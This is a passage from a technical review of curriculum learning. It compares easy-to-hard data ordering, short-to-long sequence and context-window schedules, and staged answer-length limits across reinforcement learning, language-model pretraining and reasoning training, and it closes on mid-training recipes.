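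*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness that *No Regrets* acknowledges, which is that choosing from random levels stops working when the space of levels is so large that hardly any random level is useful. The new method gives the level generator more frequent feedback and uses a new estimate of regret that identifies difficult levels better. It consistently beat earlier methods, and by more in larger environments. Three of the researchers had also worked on *No Regrets*, so some critics of regret are still working with it. Learnability also applies more narrowly than regret, since p(1 − p) only makes sense when each attempt either succeeds or fails.

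### What these methods need and how they fail

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Reverse curriculum | resets to any state, one example of success, and actions that the agent can undo |
| Demonstration from its end | one complete demonstration and resets to any point in it |
| Goal generation | a range of goals in which neighbouring goals take similar skills |
| Hindsight replay | a rule that finds a goal which any given state satisfies |
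| Level replay | levels that the simulator can reproduce exactly |
| PAIRED and ACCEL | control over how levels are built |

Most of these requirements are easy to meet in a simulator but difficult to meet in the real world. After a real robot drops a glass, for example, nobody can reset the scene to the moment before it hit the floor. Jiang and colleagues note that building a completely accurate driving simulator would require solving the driving problem itself. Agents can still train in a simulator and then move to the real world, as the robot hand did.

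An agent may forget what it learned earlier as the curriculum moves on, so Florensa and colleagues, in both of their methods, drew a third of the starting states or goals from earlier rounds. A curriculum can also produce useless tasks. Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot against an adversary that could push its joints, and limited the adversary's strength at first. When they removed the limit, an adversary rewarded for the robot's failure made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. An adversary rewarded for regret kept the task solvable.

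### A larger effect than in supervised learning

In supervised experiments on photographs and ordinary text, curricula changed final accuracy by a few points at most, unless the labels were wrong or training was very short. In these reinforcement learning experiments, the curriculum often determined whether the agent learned the task at all. The closest supervised results come from artificial problems such as parities, where a learner that improves gradually also gets almost no signal at first.

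The size of the effect depends on how rare the reward is. On Procgen, where agents made progress with uniform sampling, choosing levels improved scores by 28% on average. On the robot arm tasks, agents without hindsight replay learned nothing. On the navigation task, random levels were enough for good average performance, and better selection mainly helped in the worst cases.

Like other adaptive curricula, these methods don't isolate the effect of order. Researchers could isolate it with the same shuffling test, by training a new agent on the starting states from a successful reverse curriculum in random order. In the 20-choice task, the new agent would still learn but might need up to 20 times as many attempts. On the ring and key tasks, it might not learn at all, since the arm made so little progress when it trained on a random mixture of easy and hard starts.

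## Pretraining runs on text sorted by difficulty

Rare rewards aren't a problem in pretraining, because the text supplies the right answer at every step. Sorting the text might still speed up training or improve the final model. Bengio and colleagues found a small gain from sorting in 2009, but early attempts with newer models mostly found none.

### Null results on small corpora

In *Curriculum Learning for Language Modeling*, Campos (2021) trained ELMo, a recurrent language model, on two collections of Wikipedia articles with about 2.5 million and 104 million tokens. The curricula used the competence method of Platanios and colleagues. Campos ranked the samples by six scores: length, the rarity of single words, the rarity of word pairs, the rarity of word triples, the variety of parts of speech, and the depth of the grammatical tree. Campos then measured how well each model served as a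 starting point for GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests scored from 0 to 1.

| Training | Small corpus | Large corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Original code, ordinary training | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Curriculum code, all data from the start | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Curriculum code, random ranking | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Curriculum code, six difficulty rankings | 0.61–0.63 | 0.64–0.66 |

The curricula beat ordinary training on the small corpus, but most of the gain came from the curriculum code, which also beat ordinary training when run without a curriculum. On the large corpus, ordinary training did best. The results also list a second, unexplained score of 0.53 for length on the small corpus.

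This was a weak test, though, because the models trained with the new code predicted text too badly to show much about what a curriculum would do in a run that works. The original code shuffled the text and went through it in order, whereas the new code drew samples with replacement and padded the short ones. On the small corpus, perplexity on held-out text was 151 with the original code and 770 with the new code and no curriculum. On the large corpus, it was 36 with the original code and over 1,000 with every curriculum.

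In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, which *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) calls a developmentally realistic amount. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that one curriculum brought a significant improvement in the first round, but that the most consistent gains came from new architectures, new training objectives, cleaner data and better tuning. Inamdar and colleagues list several BabyLM curricula that failed to beat the baseline, including some based on linguistic features, some that followed the model's own progress and some that used a teacher model.

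*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curriculum learning was again the most popular approach, but the best entries again changed the architecture or the objective. One winner in the 10-million-word track favoured hard examples by hiding the words that the model found hardest to predict and training it to fill them in. It scored 58.3 on the language tasks, against 57.3 for the best baseline. The strongest baselines already trained on short sequences first, so a new curriculum had to improve on a model that already used one.

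*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced the latest BabyLM round, and *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) examines the distribution and order of data in multilingual pretraining. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a leading entry that trained on short texts before the full corpus. This raised its average score on language-understanding tests to 60.99, from 59.70 for a similar model without a curriculum.

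### Over 200 models and six difficulty scores

*Beyond Random Sampling* reports much more favourable results. Yang Zhang and colleagues trained over 200 models, most of them with 0.5 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of English web text. They started with 15 difficulty scores and kept six that overlapped little.

| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | how compactly the text can be stored | large savings when paced or interleaved |
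| Lexical diversity | variety of words, adjusted for length | best as a warm-up, but worse than random order when interleaved |
| Flesch Reading Ease | length of words and sentences | slow start, ahead at the end |
| Number of tokens | length of the text | gains with every schedule |
| Fertility | tokens per word | faster in the middle of training when paced |
| Perplexity | how badly a reference model predicts the text | early gains, then a drop |

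The experiments compared three kinds of schedule. The first sorted all the text strictly from easy to hard. The second divided it into ten groups and moved through them in order, with random sampling inside each group. The third cycled from easy to hard ten times, using a billion tokens per cycle. Accuracy was the average over eight tests of common sense, reading and knowledge.

Strict sorting by any score except Flesch Reading Ease beat random order for about the first four billion tokens, after which the gap narrowed. Across the successful combinations, the team reports that curricula needed 18% to 45% fewer steps to reach the baseline's performance. The 45% figure slightly overstates the reduction because it counts steps to 99.5% of the baseline's best accuracy. The largest reduction for matching that accuracy fully was 42%, with compression ratio as the score and repeated cycles, and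 that model also finished 2.2% ahead.

Sorting by perplexity probably failed because the text with the highest perplexity is often garbled, and sorting puts it all at the end. Perplexity worked best with a schedule that spent 26% of the training budget on the easiest tenth of the text and only 0.3% on the hardest. That schedule also changes which text the model trains on, so its gains don't come from order alone.

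Sorting by Flesch Reading Ease produced a different odd result, in which accuracy started below the baseline and rose steadily. A high Flesch score means a text is easy to read, and the paper describes sorting scores in ascending order. Unless the team reversed the scale first, this curriculum put the hardest prose at the start, which would fit the low early accuracy.

The most practical result came from using a curriculum as a warm-up. The team trained models on 10 billion sorted tokens and then on 10 billion new tokens in random order. When the text was sorted by lexical diversity, the model stayed ahead of the baseline throughout the second phase, by 2.6% if it continued from the end of the sorted phase and by 3.5% if it continued from the best checkpoint. The lower figure is a fairer estimate of sorting's effect, because stopping at the best checkpoint also skips some of the hardest text.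 Warm-ups improved larger models, with one and three billion parameters, by 2.0% to 3.2%. When the team extended the run from the best checkpoint to 100 billion tokens, the lead was still about 3.1 points.

They also ran a control that most studies of adaptive curricula lack. For three of the curricula, they took the text the model had read up to its best checkpoint, shuffled it, and trained a new model on it. The new models beat the ordinary baseline but did worse than the models that had read the same text in the curriculum's order. Part of the gain therefore came from which text the curricula selected, and the rest came from the order.

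These gains are probably not luck, since the team ran six of the best settings three times each and found little overlap with the baseline. But the models were weak, so the results may not carry over to the harder skills of a fully trained model. After training on 10 billion tokens, a model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 46.5% on the eight tests, where guessing would give about 41%, and it did no better than guessing on three of them.

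All the runs used a constant learning rate. If the rate had decayed, a random-order run might have closed some of the gap, as in the comparisons that Kaddour and colleagues criticised. Decay would also have shrunk the updates on the hard text at the end of a sorted run.

### Small models and 300 billion tokens

Elgaar and Amiri studied much longer runs. They used Pythia, a family of language models designed for research on training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each model read 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public mixture of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. Every run used the same samples, either in random order or sorted from low to high by age of acquisition, word frequency or verb variety. For a model with a billion parameters, they could run only the random and verb-variety orders.

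Sorting by ascending word frequency puts rare words first, the opposite of what Bengio and colleagues did. Samples full of rare strings, such as source code, have a lower loss than ordinary prose, so this order runs from easy to hard if difficulty is measured by loss.

Elgaar and Amiri looked mainly at the stability of training. Their first measure is the gradient noise scale, which compares the disagreement between batches with the direction they share:

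noise scale = (total variance of the gradients) / (squared length of their average)

If the average gradient has a length of 2 and the gradients scatter around it with a total variance of 40, the noise scale is 40/2² = 10. The program would have to average ten gradients to bring the noise down to the strength of the signal. In the models with 14 to 70 million parameters, random order tended to produce a higher noise scale than the curricula, particularly late in training. In larger models the difference was small and inconsistent.

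The second measure concerns the output head, the layer that turns the model's internal summary of the text into a score for every possible next token. In the smallest Pythia model, the summary has only 128 numbers, and the head has to produce about 50,000 scores from them. Small models can run up against this limit late in training, and the head then comes to depend on a few dominant patterns. This is output-head saturation. To detect it, Elgaar and Amiri broke the head down into r independent directions, calculated each direction's share p of the total strength, and computed

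singular entropy = Σ p log(r p)

A higher value means the head's strength is spread less evenly across its directions. With four equal directions, the value is 0. If one direction has 97% of the strength and the others have 1% each, it is 1.22, close to the maximum of 1.39.

In models of up to 160 million parameters trained on randomly ordered text, singular entropy rose sharply late in training, and loss fell at first but then rose. This did not happen under the curricula. Order made little difference at 410 million parameters, and the differences in the billion-parameter comparison were also smaller than those in the small models.

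To check whether direction matters, Elgaar and Amiri trained a 31-million-parameter model on the verb-variety order in reverse. For most of training, it was less accurate than the model trained on the original order, and the late advantage disappeared. But its singular entropy also stayed well below that of random order. So easy-first order helped accuracy, while sorting in either direction gave some protection against saturation, perhaps because it groups similar samples together.

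Accuracy rose on some points of grammar and fell on others. BLiMP, a set of grammar tests, checks whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. This table shows final accuracy (%) on two of its tests, one on questions with a missing object and one on phrases such as "at least five".

| Parameters | Missing object: verb variety | Missing object: random | "At least": verb variety | "At least": frequency | "At least": random |
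|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 54.6 | 42.4 | 31.4 | 35.5 | 61.9 |
| 31 million | 74.2 | 55.5 | 47.4 | 62.6 | 63.1 |
| 70 million | 77.5 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 43.8 | 75.5 |
| 160 million | 76.2 | 75.0 | 77.6 | 80.5 | 95.3 |
| 410 million | 82.2 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 89.1 | 85.6 |

Ordering by verb variety raised scores on the first test by about 9 points on average. On the second test it lowered them by 13, close to the loss of about 14 from ordering by frequency that Elgaar and Amiri emphasise. They picked these tests because the differences between orders were large, so chance may have inflated those differences. By 410 million parameters, the orders were within four points of each other on both tests.

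### Sorting by words also sorts by source

As the frequency order showed, sorting text by difficulty also changes when the model reads code, medical abstracts and web pages. Sorting by age of acquisition or verb variety orders these sources differently. Average loss is low for code and for physics or mathematics papers and high for general web text, so part of the correlation between the word scores and loss only reflects where the text came from.

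Some of this is an artifact of the scoring. The age and frequency scores come from lists of English words, and the software gives 0 to any word that isn't on the list. As a result, much code, numerical data and foreign text comes first in the ordering.

A model trained on most of its code early and most of its web text late might be more or less stable for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that their runs can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source order. They suggest sorting by difficulty within each source, or keeping the mix of sources the same at every stage of the curriculum.

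### A trillion tokens in order

*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a full-scale run that used a curriculum. The ZGCM team, at two research institutes in Zhongguancun, trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model on about 4.2 trillion tokens before mid-training. For the first 0.99 trillion tokens, the team ordered general text from simple to complex vocabulary and mixed in code and mathematics separately, in random order. It did not order the rest of the training data by complexity.

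The team left code and mathematics out of the sorting because vocabulary is a poor measure of their difficulty. Among 25,000 code files, the three ranked simplest included a program that builds a grid from tiles, and the three ranked most complex included a two-line script that loads a data file. In mathematics, a puzzle about routing wires around obstacles ranked near the easy end, and a one-line statement of the associative law of addition ranked near the hard end.

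Before the full run, they compared two 7-billion-parameter models after training each on 10 billion tokens. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the test text using the model's predictions (lower is better).

| Test text | Random order | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.99 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 1.03 | 1.12 |
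| ARC (science questions) | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 1.05 | 1.08 |

The team warns that the test samples for code didn't match, so the very large improvement measured there shows only the direction of the effect. On mathematics, where the samples matched, the gain was 3%. The team also removed documents with extreme complexity scores, usually corrupted text, only from the curriculum run, so cleaner data could account for some of the gain.

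Strangely, the benefit also appeared in code and mathematics, which neither run sorted, while results on general text, which the curriculum did sort, got worse. Simple prose may interfere less with learning code at the start, but the comparison doesn't test this. The full run shows that a team can sort a trillion tokens and still train a competitive model, but it had no random-order counterpart, so it doesn't show that the sorting helped.

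### Why the studies disagree

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Learning rate | Text in sorted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Random Sampling*, main runs | 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 20 | constant | all of it |
| *Beyond Random Sampling*, longest run | 0.5 billion | 100 billion | 200 | constant | at most the first 10 billion tokens |
| Elgaar and Amiri | 14–410 million | 300 billion | 730–21,000 | falling | all of it |
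| *ZGCM-1*, test | 7 billion | 10 billion | 1.4 | constant in the full run | general text |

Training length explains some of the disagreement. Elgaar and Amiri found little difference between orders in their small models at 10 to 60 billion tokens. Random order caused problems only later, after training on thousands of tokens per parameter. Yang Zhang's team found faster learning near the start of training. These are probably separate effects, one on learning speed and the other on the late breakdown of very small models.

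Model size explains less, because the models with 410 million and 0.5 billion parameters are nearly the same size. Order made little difference to the first after 300 billion tokens, but the second still led its random-order baseline by about 3 points after 100 billion. The constant learning rate may be the reason, since it could have held that baseline back. The difficulty scores also differ. Sorting the Pile by verb variety pushes whole sources to one end of training, while sorting fairly uniform web text by lexical diversity doesn't. Finally, the two teams emphasised different outcomes, and average test accuracy could improve without a change in stability.

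The data a model sees last could also matter. A run that uses sorting only as a warm-up ends on a random mixture, which resembles ordinary text. Elgaar and Amiri kept the data sorted to the end, so their models finished on the highest-scoring samples, which included keyword lists and lists of verbs.

The worse scores on general text in the ZGCM test are harder to reconcile with the gains in *Beyond Random Sampling*, because both teams sorted general text and trained on 10 billion tokens. But a 7-billion-parameter model has barely begun to learn after 10 billion tokens. Bits per byte also measures how well a model predicts the wording of a text, which can get worse while its answers become more accurate.

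### What changes with a single pass

ELMo trained for ten passes over its corpus, and recent BabyLM rules allow about as many. In the three larger studies, the models trained mostly on new text, so later passes couldn't erase the effect of an early ordering.

A model trained on strictly sorted text may forget the easy text. Repeated cycles from easy to hard reduce this risk by bringing easy text back ten times, but they helped consistently only when the text was sorted by compression ratio or number of tokens. Warm-ups avoid the risk by returning to a random mixture, and they gave the most consistent gains at every model size that Yang Zhang's team tried. The lead from at most 10 billion sorted tokens persisted through about 90 billion unsorted ones, so sorting only the first tenth of a run can have a lasting effect. Sorting also costs very little. Scoring 10 billion tokens took less than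 half an hour on a large server and cost under two dollars, while training the 0.5-billion-parameter model on them took about 84 hours on a graphics processor.

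## Training on short sequences before long ones

The number of tokens was one of the better difficulty scores in *Beyond Random Sampling*. Unlike other kinds of difficulty, length also changes how much computation each training step takes, so a curriculum that starts with short sequences can save compute even if the model learns nothing extra from it. Researchers can also build such a curriculum without reordering the data, by cutting the same documents into short pieces early in training and longer pieces later.

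### The cost of a long sequence

In a transformer, each token attends to itself and to every token before it. The number of pairs therefore grows with the square of the length:

| | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in one sequence | 2 million | 32 million |
| Average pairs per token | 1,000 | 4,000 |

A sequence four times as long takes 16 times as much computation for attention, or four times as much per token.

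Sequence length affects total computation much less than it affects attention, because the rest of the network does the same work per token at any length. In *Dataset Decomposition* (2024), Pouransari and colleagues at Apple timed a model with a billion parameters on updates of 65,536 tokens each. An update took 243 milliseconds with sequences of about 2,000 tokens and 304 milliseconds with sequences of about 8,000, or 25% more. Shortening sequences that are already short also saves little time. In *Shortformer* (2020), Press, Smith and Lewis found that a smaller model trained twice as fast on 256-token sequences as on 3,072-token ones, but cutting them to 32 tokens made almost no further difference.

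Long sequences already contain easier examples, because a language model predicts every token in a sequence and the early tokens have little context before them. In a sequence of 8,000 tokens, an eighth of the predictions have fewer than 1,000 tokens of context.

### Growing the context window in pretraining

The context window is the stretch of text that a model can use at once. Press and colleagues trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia for 205 passes, first with a short window and then with one of 3,072 tokens. The best schedule used 128 tokens for the first 50 passes. It lowered perplexity to 17.52, compared with 18.65 for training at full length throughout, and took 87% of the time. Switching after 200 passes, with only five left at full length, was too late, and perplexity was 23.80, about the same as for a model trained only on 128-token pieces.

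Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SkyLadder*, tested a gradual version on models with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. At step t the window is

w(t) = min(final length, starting length + αt)

With a starting length of 32 and α = 1/8, the window reaches 8,192 tokens after about 64% of training. The order of the text stays the same, and only the distance that each token can look back changes. Training windows usually contain several unrelated documents, so Zhu and colleagues also ran versions in which tokens could attend only to their own document. This table gives average accuracy (%) with a fixed window, then with a growing one:

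| Final window | Tokens attend to | Standard tests | Long-text tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | anything in the window | 52.5 → 55.2 | 11.1 → 12.3 |
| 8,192 | their own document | 54.3 → 54.8 | 12.7 → 13.9 |
| 32,768 | anything in the window | 50.7 → 54.3 | 9.7 → 13.5 |
| 32,768 | their own document | 54.0 → 54.9 | 13.0 → 14.4 |

These are gains in quality, because both runs in each pair used the same number of tokens. When tokens could attend to anything in the window, the growing window also reduced training time by 13% at 8,192 tokens and 22% at 32,768.

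Most of the gain on standard tests disappears when tokens can attend only to their own document. On those tests, a short window probably helps mainly by hiding unrelated text, which a mask can do from the start without a curriculum. On the long-text tests, a gain of more than a point remains even with the mask.

Pouransari and colleagues also changed the order of the data. They split each document into pieces whose lengths are powers of two, so a document of 1,300 tokens becomes pieces of 1,024, 256, 16 and 4. Every model in the next table trained on the same number of tokens from each of six lengths, from 256 to 8,192. The last column shows accuracy on questions whose answer lies in one of 10 to 30 documents.

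| Order of lengths | Standard tests | Multi-document questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.8 | 23.0 |
| Short to long, sharp transitions, once | 54.1 | 27.0 |
| Short to long, sharp transitions, eight cycles | 54.9 | 24.1 |
| Short to long, gentler transitions, eight cycles | 54.4 | 28.0 |
| Long to short, sharp transitions, once | 50.3 | 19.6 |

This tests order more cleanly than most experiments do, because the models see the same total amount of each length. Random variation between runs was about 0.3 points on the standard tests and 1.6 on the questions, so training from long to short clearly hurt performance. This may be partly because the models finished training on short pieces, while the tests included long inputs. Sorting by length also sorts by source, because the longest texts are often books.

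*Dataset Decomposition* claims a training speedup of up to six times, but the order of lengths accounts for only part of the method's improvement over ordinary training. Ordinary training on 8,192-token windows scored 51.5 on standard tests and 24.4 on multi-document questions. Splitting the documents into pieces of different lengths and training on them in random order raised the standard-test score to 53.8, which was most of the gain on those tests. It did not improve the score on multi-document questions, so the whole gain there came from putting short pieces first.

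### Warm-up against unstable training

Li, Zhang and He (2021), in *The Stability-Efficiency Dilemma*, used short sequences to reduce sudden jumps in the loss. Large batches and high learning rates make training faster but can cause these jumps. In a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the jumps were most common early in training and with long sequences. When Li and colleagues alternated 900 steps of 128-token sequences with 100 steps of 1,024-token sequences, most of the jumps came at the switch to the longer ones.

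Their remedy, sequence length warm-up, starts with sequences of 8 or 64 tokens and increases the length linearly to the full 1,024 or 2,048. They compared it with two-stage training, as in *Shortformer*, and with starting from smaller batches of full-length sequences. All four runs in this table used large batches and 157 billion tokens. A spike is a step on which the loss exceeds its previous minimum by more than 20%, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

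| Method | Steps with a spike | Highest loss relative to previous minimum | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length throughout | 1,381 | 5.65 | 55.1% |
| Smaller batches first | 1,179 | 4.32 | 56.4% |
| Two stages of length | 219 | 2.86 | 57.2% |
| Gradual warm-up | 0 | 1.02 | 58.5% |

Starting with smaller batches also reduces the number of tokens per update but doesn't give the same stability, so the stability must come from the short sequences themselves. The two-stage run diverged when the sequence length switched from 128 to 1,024 tokens. Li and colleagues think the model had overfitted to the shorter length.

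The time saved came mostly from making large batches usable. With small batches, full-length training took 341 hours and reached 57.3% on LAMBADA. Warm-up with large batches reached 58.2% after 121 hours. But warm-up with small batches took 364 hours for the same number of tokens, because short sequences meant more updates, and gained only 0.6 points. A team whose training is already stable can therefore expect less benefit from warm-up. Li and colleagues say they don't know why long sequences destabilise training. They found only a weak correlation (about 0.25) with extreme variation in the gradients.

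### Extending the window at the end

Developers now commonly train with a moderate context window for nearly the whole run and lengthen it in a final stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training, followed by an extension stage of 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter model. The finished models handle about 65,000 tokens. In *ArchSpace* (2026), the baseline models train with 8,000-token windows, then on about 10 billion tokens with 64,000-token windows. Long windows are used for such a small share of the training tokens that they add little to the total compute.

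One schedule that Zhu and colleagues tested imitates this practice, using a window of 4,000 tokens for about 97 billion tokens and 32,000 for the last 3 billion. Its accuracy on long-text tests was 2.7%, compared with 13.5% for the straight-line schedule and 9.7% for training at full length throughout. This is evidence against a very short extension, but Olmo 3 had at least 16 times as many tokens to adapt to the longer window. The extension runs in *ArchSpace* also warm up the learning rate again, and its Olmo model adjusts how it represents position. A fair test would give the late extension these advantages and compare it with gradual growth at equal compute.

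### Longer numbers and deeper programs

Length can also measure how much work a problem requires. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a recurrent network to read short computer programs one character at a time and write their output. One program starts with 8,584, adds 920 eight times, then adds 1,500 and 7,567, and prints 25,011. They set a program's difficulty by the number of digits in its numbers and by its nesting, the number of times it combines operations.

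They compared four ways to train for a target difficulty:

- no curriculum, with every program at the target difficulty;
- a plain curriculum, which adds a digit whenever progress stops, then adds a level of nesting and returns to one digit;
- a mixture, which picks the number of digits and the nesting at random up to the target;
- a combination, which takes some programs from the plain curriculum and some from the mixture.

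The plain curriculum sometimes did worse than no curriculum. The combination did best on programs of every difficulty, and a network trained with it learned to add two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. On a third task, repeating a string of digits from memory, the mixture sometimes did as well as the combination or better. The accuracies somewhat overstate the network's ability, because it received the correct earlier digits while predicting each new one.

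Zaremba and Sutskever attribute the plain curriculum's failure to the network's fixed amount of memory. A network that has to store only five digits gains nothing by leaving memory unused, so it spreads them across all of it. To store a sixth digit, it has to rearrange what it has learned. Including some long numbers from the start keeps the network from settling into an arrangement that suits only short ones.

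They did not inspect the network's memory to check this. Forgetting could also have contributed, because the network got no practice on long numbers whenever the plain curriculum returned to one digit. The explanation may also apply less to transformers, which can access earlier tokens directly. But the practical lesson, to include some long examples from the beginning, is consistent with the composition theorem, in which a mixture of lengths was enough.

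### Staged limits on answer length

When a language model learns to reason by reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating its answers, so limiting their length saves compute. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 40,000 maths problems and raised the limit in stages, from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 at step 1,040 and 24,000 at step 1,520. According to *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, accuracy on AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 28.8% at the start to 33% in the first stage, 38% in the second and 43% in the third.

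Luo and colleagues used 3,800 GPU hours and estimate that directly replicating DeepSeek-R1's training would take at least 70,000. The stages explain only part of this difference, because the estimate assumes about 8,000 steps and DeepScaleR started from a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

A short limit also changes what the model learns, because an answer that the limit cuts off usually earns no reward. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, write the average reward on a problem as

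reward = (share of answers that finish) × (accuracy of finished answers)

Suppose 60% of answers finish and 70% of those are correct, for a reward of 0.42. If the model shortens its answers so that 95% finish, the reward rises to 0.57 even if only 60% of those are correct. In their first stage, the reward similarly rose over the first 100 steps while the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply.

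He and colleagues then tested whether the stages matter in two runs with a 7-billion-parameter model. One had a limit of 16,000 tokens throughout, and the other had a limit of 8,000 until step 540 and 16,000 afterwards. Both levelled off at about 60% on AIME, but the staged run took about 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps. Starting with short answers also did no lasting harm to their released maths model. The first stage shortened its average answer from 12,500 tokens to 5,400 without reducing accuracy under a 32,000-token limit, and later stages made its answers longer and more accurate.

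Nvidia's *AceReason-Nemotron* papers are more favourable to an early short stage. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), accuracy fell when the 8,000-token stage began and took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. It then rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps of the limit being raised to 16,000 tokens. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that a model that skipped the first stage failed to learn to compress its reasoning. But the model that went through that stage also had more training in total, so the two were not compared at equal compute. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the first of three limits (24,000, 32,000 and 40,000 tokens) is meant to compress overlong reasoning. It also brings different starting models to a similar answer length, so that the later stages work for all of them without much retuning.

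Training in stages isn't necessary for a good result. *JustRL* (2025) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, including the one DeepScaleR started from, in one stage with fixed settings. The models averaged 54.9% and 64.3% on nine maths tests, and training them took half the compute of more elaborate methods. The methods also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that adding stages to the *JustRL* recipe wouldn't help.

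Researchers also increase the length of training inputs in stages. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) raises the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 and then 128,000 tokens, so that a model first learns to select evidence from shorter documents.

### Chains of problems

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, made long problems by linking short ones from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one chain, a babysitter's pay sets the price of a wallet in the second problem, whose answer sets the number of pages in a letter in the third. A program can compute the final answer from the known answers to the parts, so supervising the long problems takes almost no extra work. The reward depends only on the final answer.

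Chains of problems are harder than accuracy on single problems would predict. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems but only 35.1% of chains of two. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of those chains, so it also had trouble carrying results from one problem to the next.

The curriculum used GRPO for 200 steps at each chain length from one to five. This table shows accuracy (%) by chain length for the curriculum and three alternatives that used the same compute. The models never trained on chains of six or more.

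| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random mixture of 1 to 5 | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chains of 5 only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Curriculum from 1 to 5 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

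Each stage made the next one easier to start. Training on chains of length one to four raised accuracy on chains of length five from 3.6% to 9.2%. If all the length-five chains were equally hard, all eight attempts in a group would fail 75% of the time before this training and 46% of the time afterward.

The random mixture is a doubtful control. Training on it made the model much worse at chains of two, although the mixture included them and the model could already solve a third of them. That looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of what mixtures can do. The comparison with training on single problems is more convincing, and it shows that the extra skill came from practice on chains.

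The gains carried over to other tests but were modest in absolute terms. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from one or two problems out of 30 to about three.

*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to reason through many steps without writing them out. It compared a curriculum that gradually raised the maximum number of steps with training that fixed the maximum from the start. For maximums from 96 to 128 steps, both methods reached 98% accuracy, but the curriculum used 20% to 56% less compute. At 256 steps, the curriculum still reached 98%, while training without it stalled at about 45%.

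### Habits tied to short sequences

Short-first training helps with longer inputs when they need the same skills as short ones and the model gets enough training at full length. Training on short sequences alone can leave a model unable to use long ones, even if it does well on standard tests. Pouransari and colleagues trained one model only on 1,024-token sequences. It scored 54.0 on the standard tests, as high as any of the mixtures they tried, but answered only 0.2% of the multi-document questions, whose inputs are about 2,000 to 6,000 tokens long.

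Part of the problem is how transformers represent position. Many use rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position as a set of rotations. A model trained on short windows has not been trained on the rotations that occur at greater distances. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) removes these embeddings after mid-training, just before lengthening the window. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) never uses them, because other layers in its models track position. Its developers saw no need to lengthen the window in stages and trained directly at 512,000 tokens. Gradual extension may therefore partly compensate for a limitation of rotary embeddings, and models without them may not need it.

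In reasoning, how training treats unfinished answers may also matter. *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* reports that a related 14-billion-parameter model, trained with a 32,000-token limit, could use 64,000 tokens when tested. Its developers credit a rule that ignores cut-off answers during training instead of penalising them. When He and colleagues tried similar rules in their 8,000-token stage, they found no benefit in tests at 32,000 tokens, so the rule may not be the reason.

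## Published model recipes that save the best data for last

Developers of large language models rarely sort all their text, but many change the mixture near the end of pretraining to give more weight to a smaller set of selected data. They call this stage mid-training, and also annealing when the learning rate falls at the same time. If they extend the context window, they usually do so afterwards.

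### What goes into the last stage

In early examples from 2024, developers favoured different kinds of data at the end of training: recent text for Llama 3, mathematics for OLMo 2 and instructions with answers for MiniCPM (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025, *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*). The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained on its best mixture for the last 5.7% of the run. MiniCPM also introduced the warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls quickly. The fall is a natural point to bring in better data.

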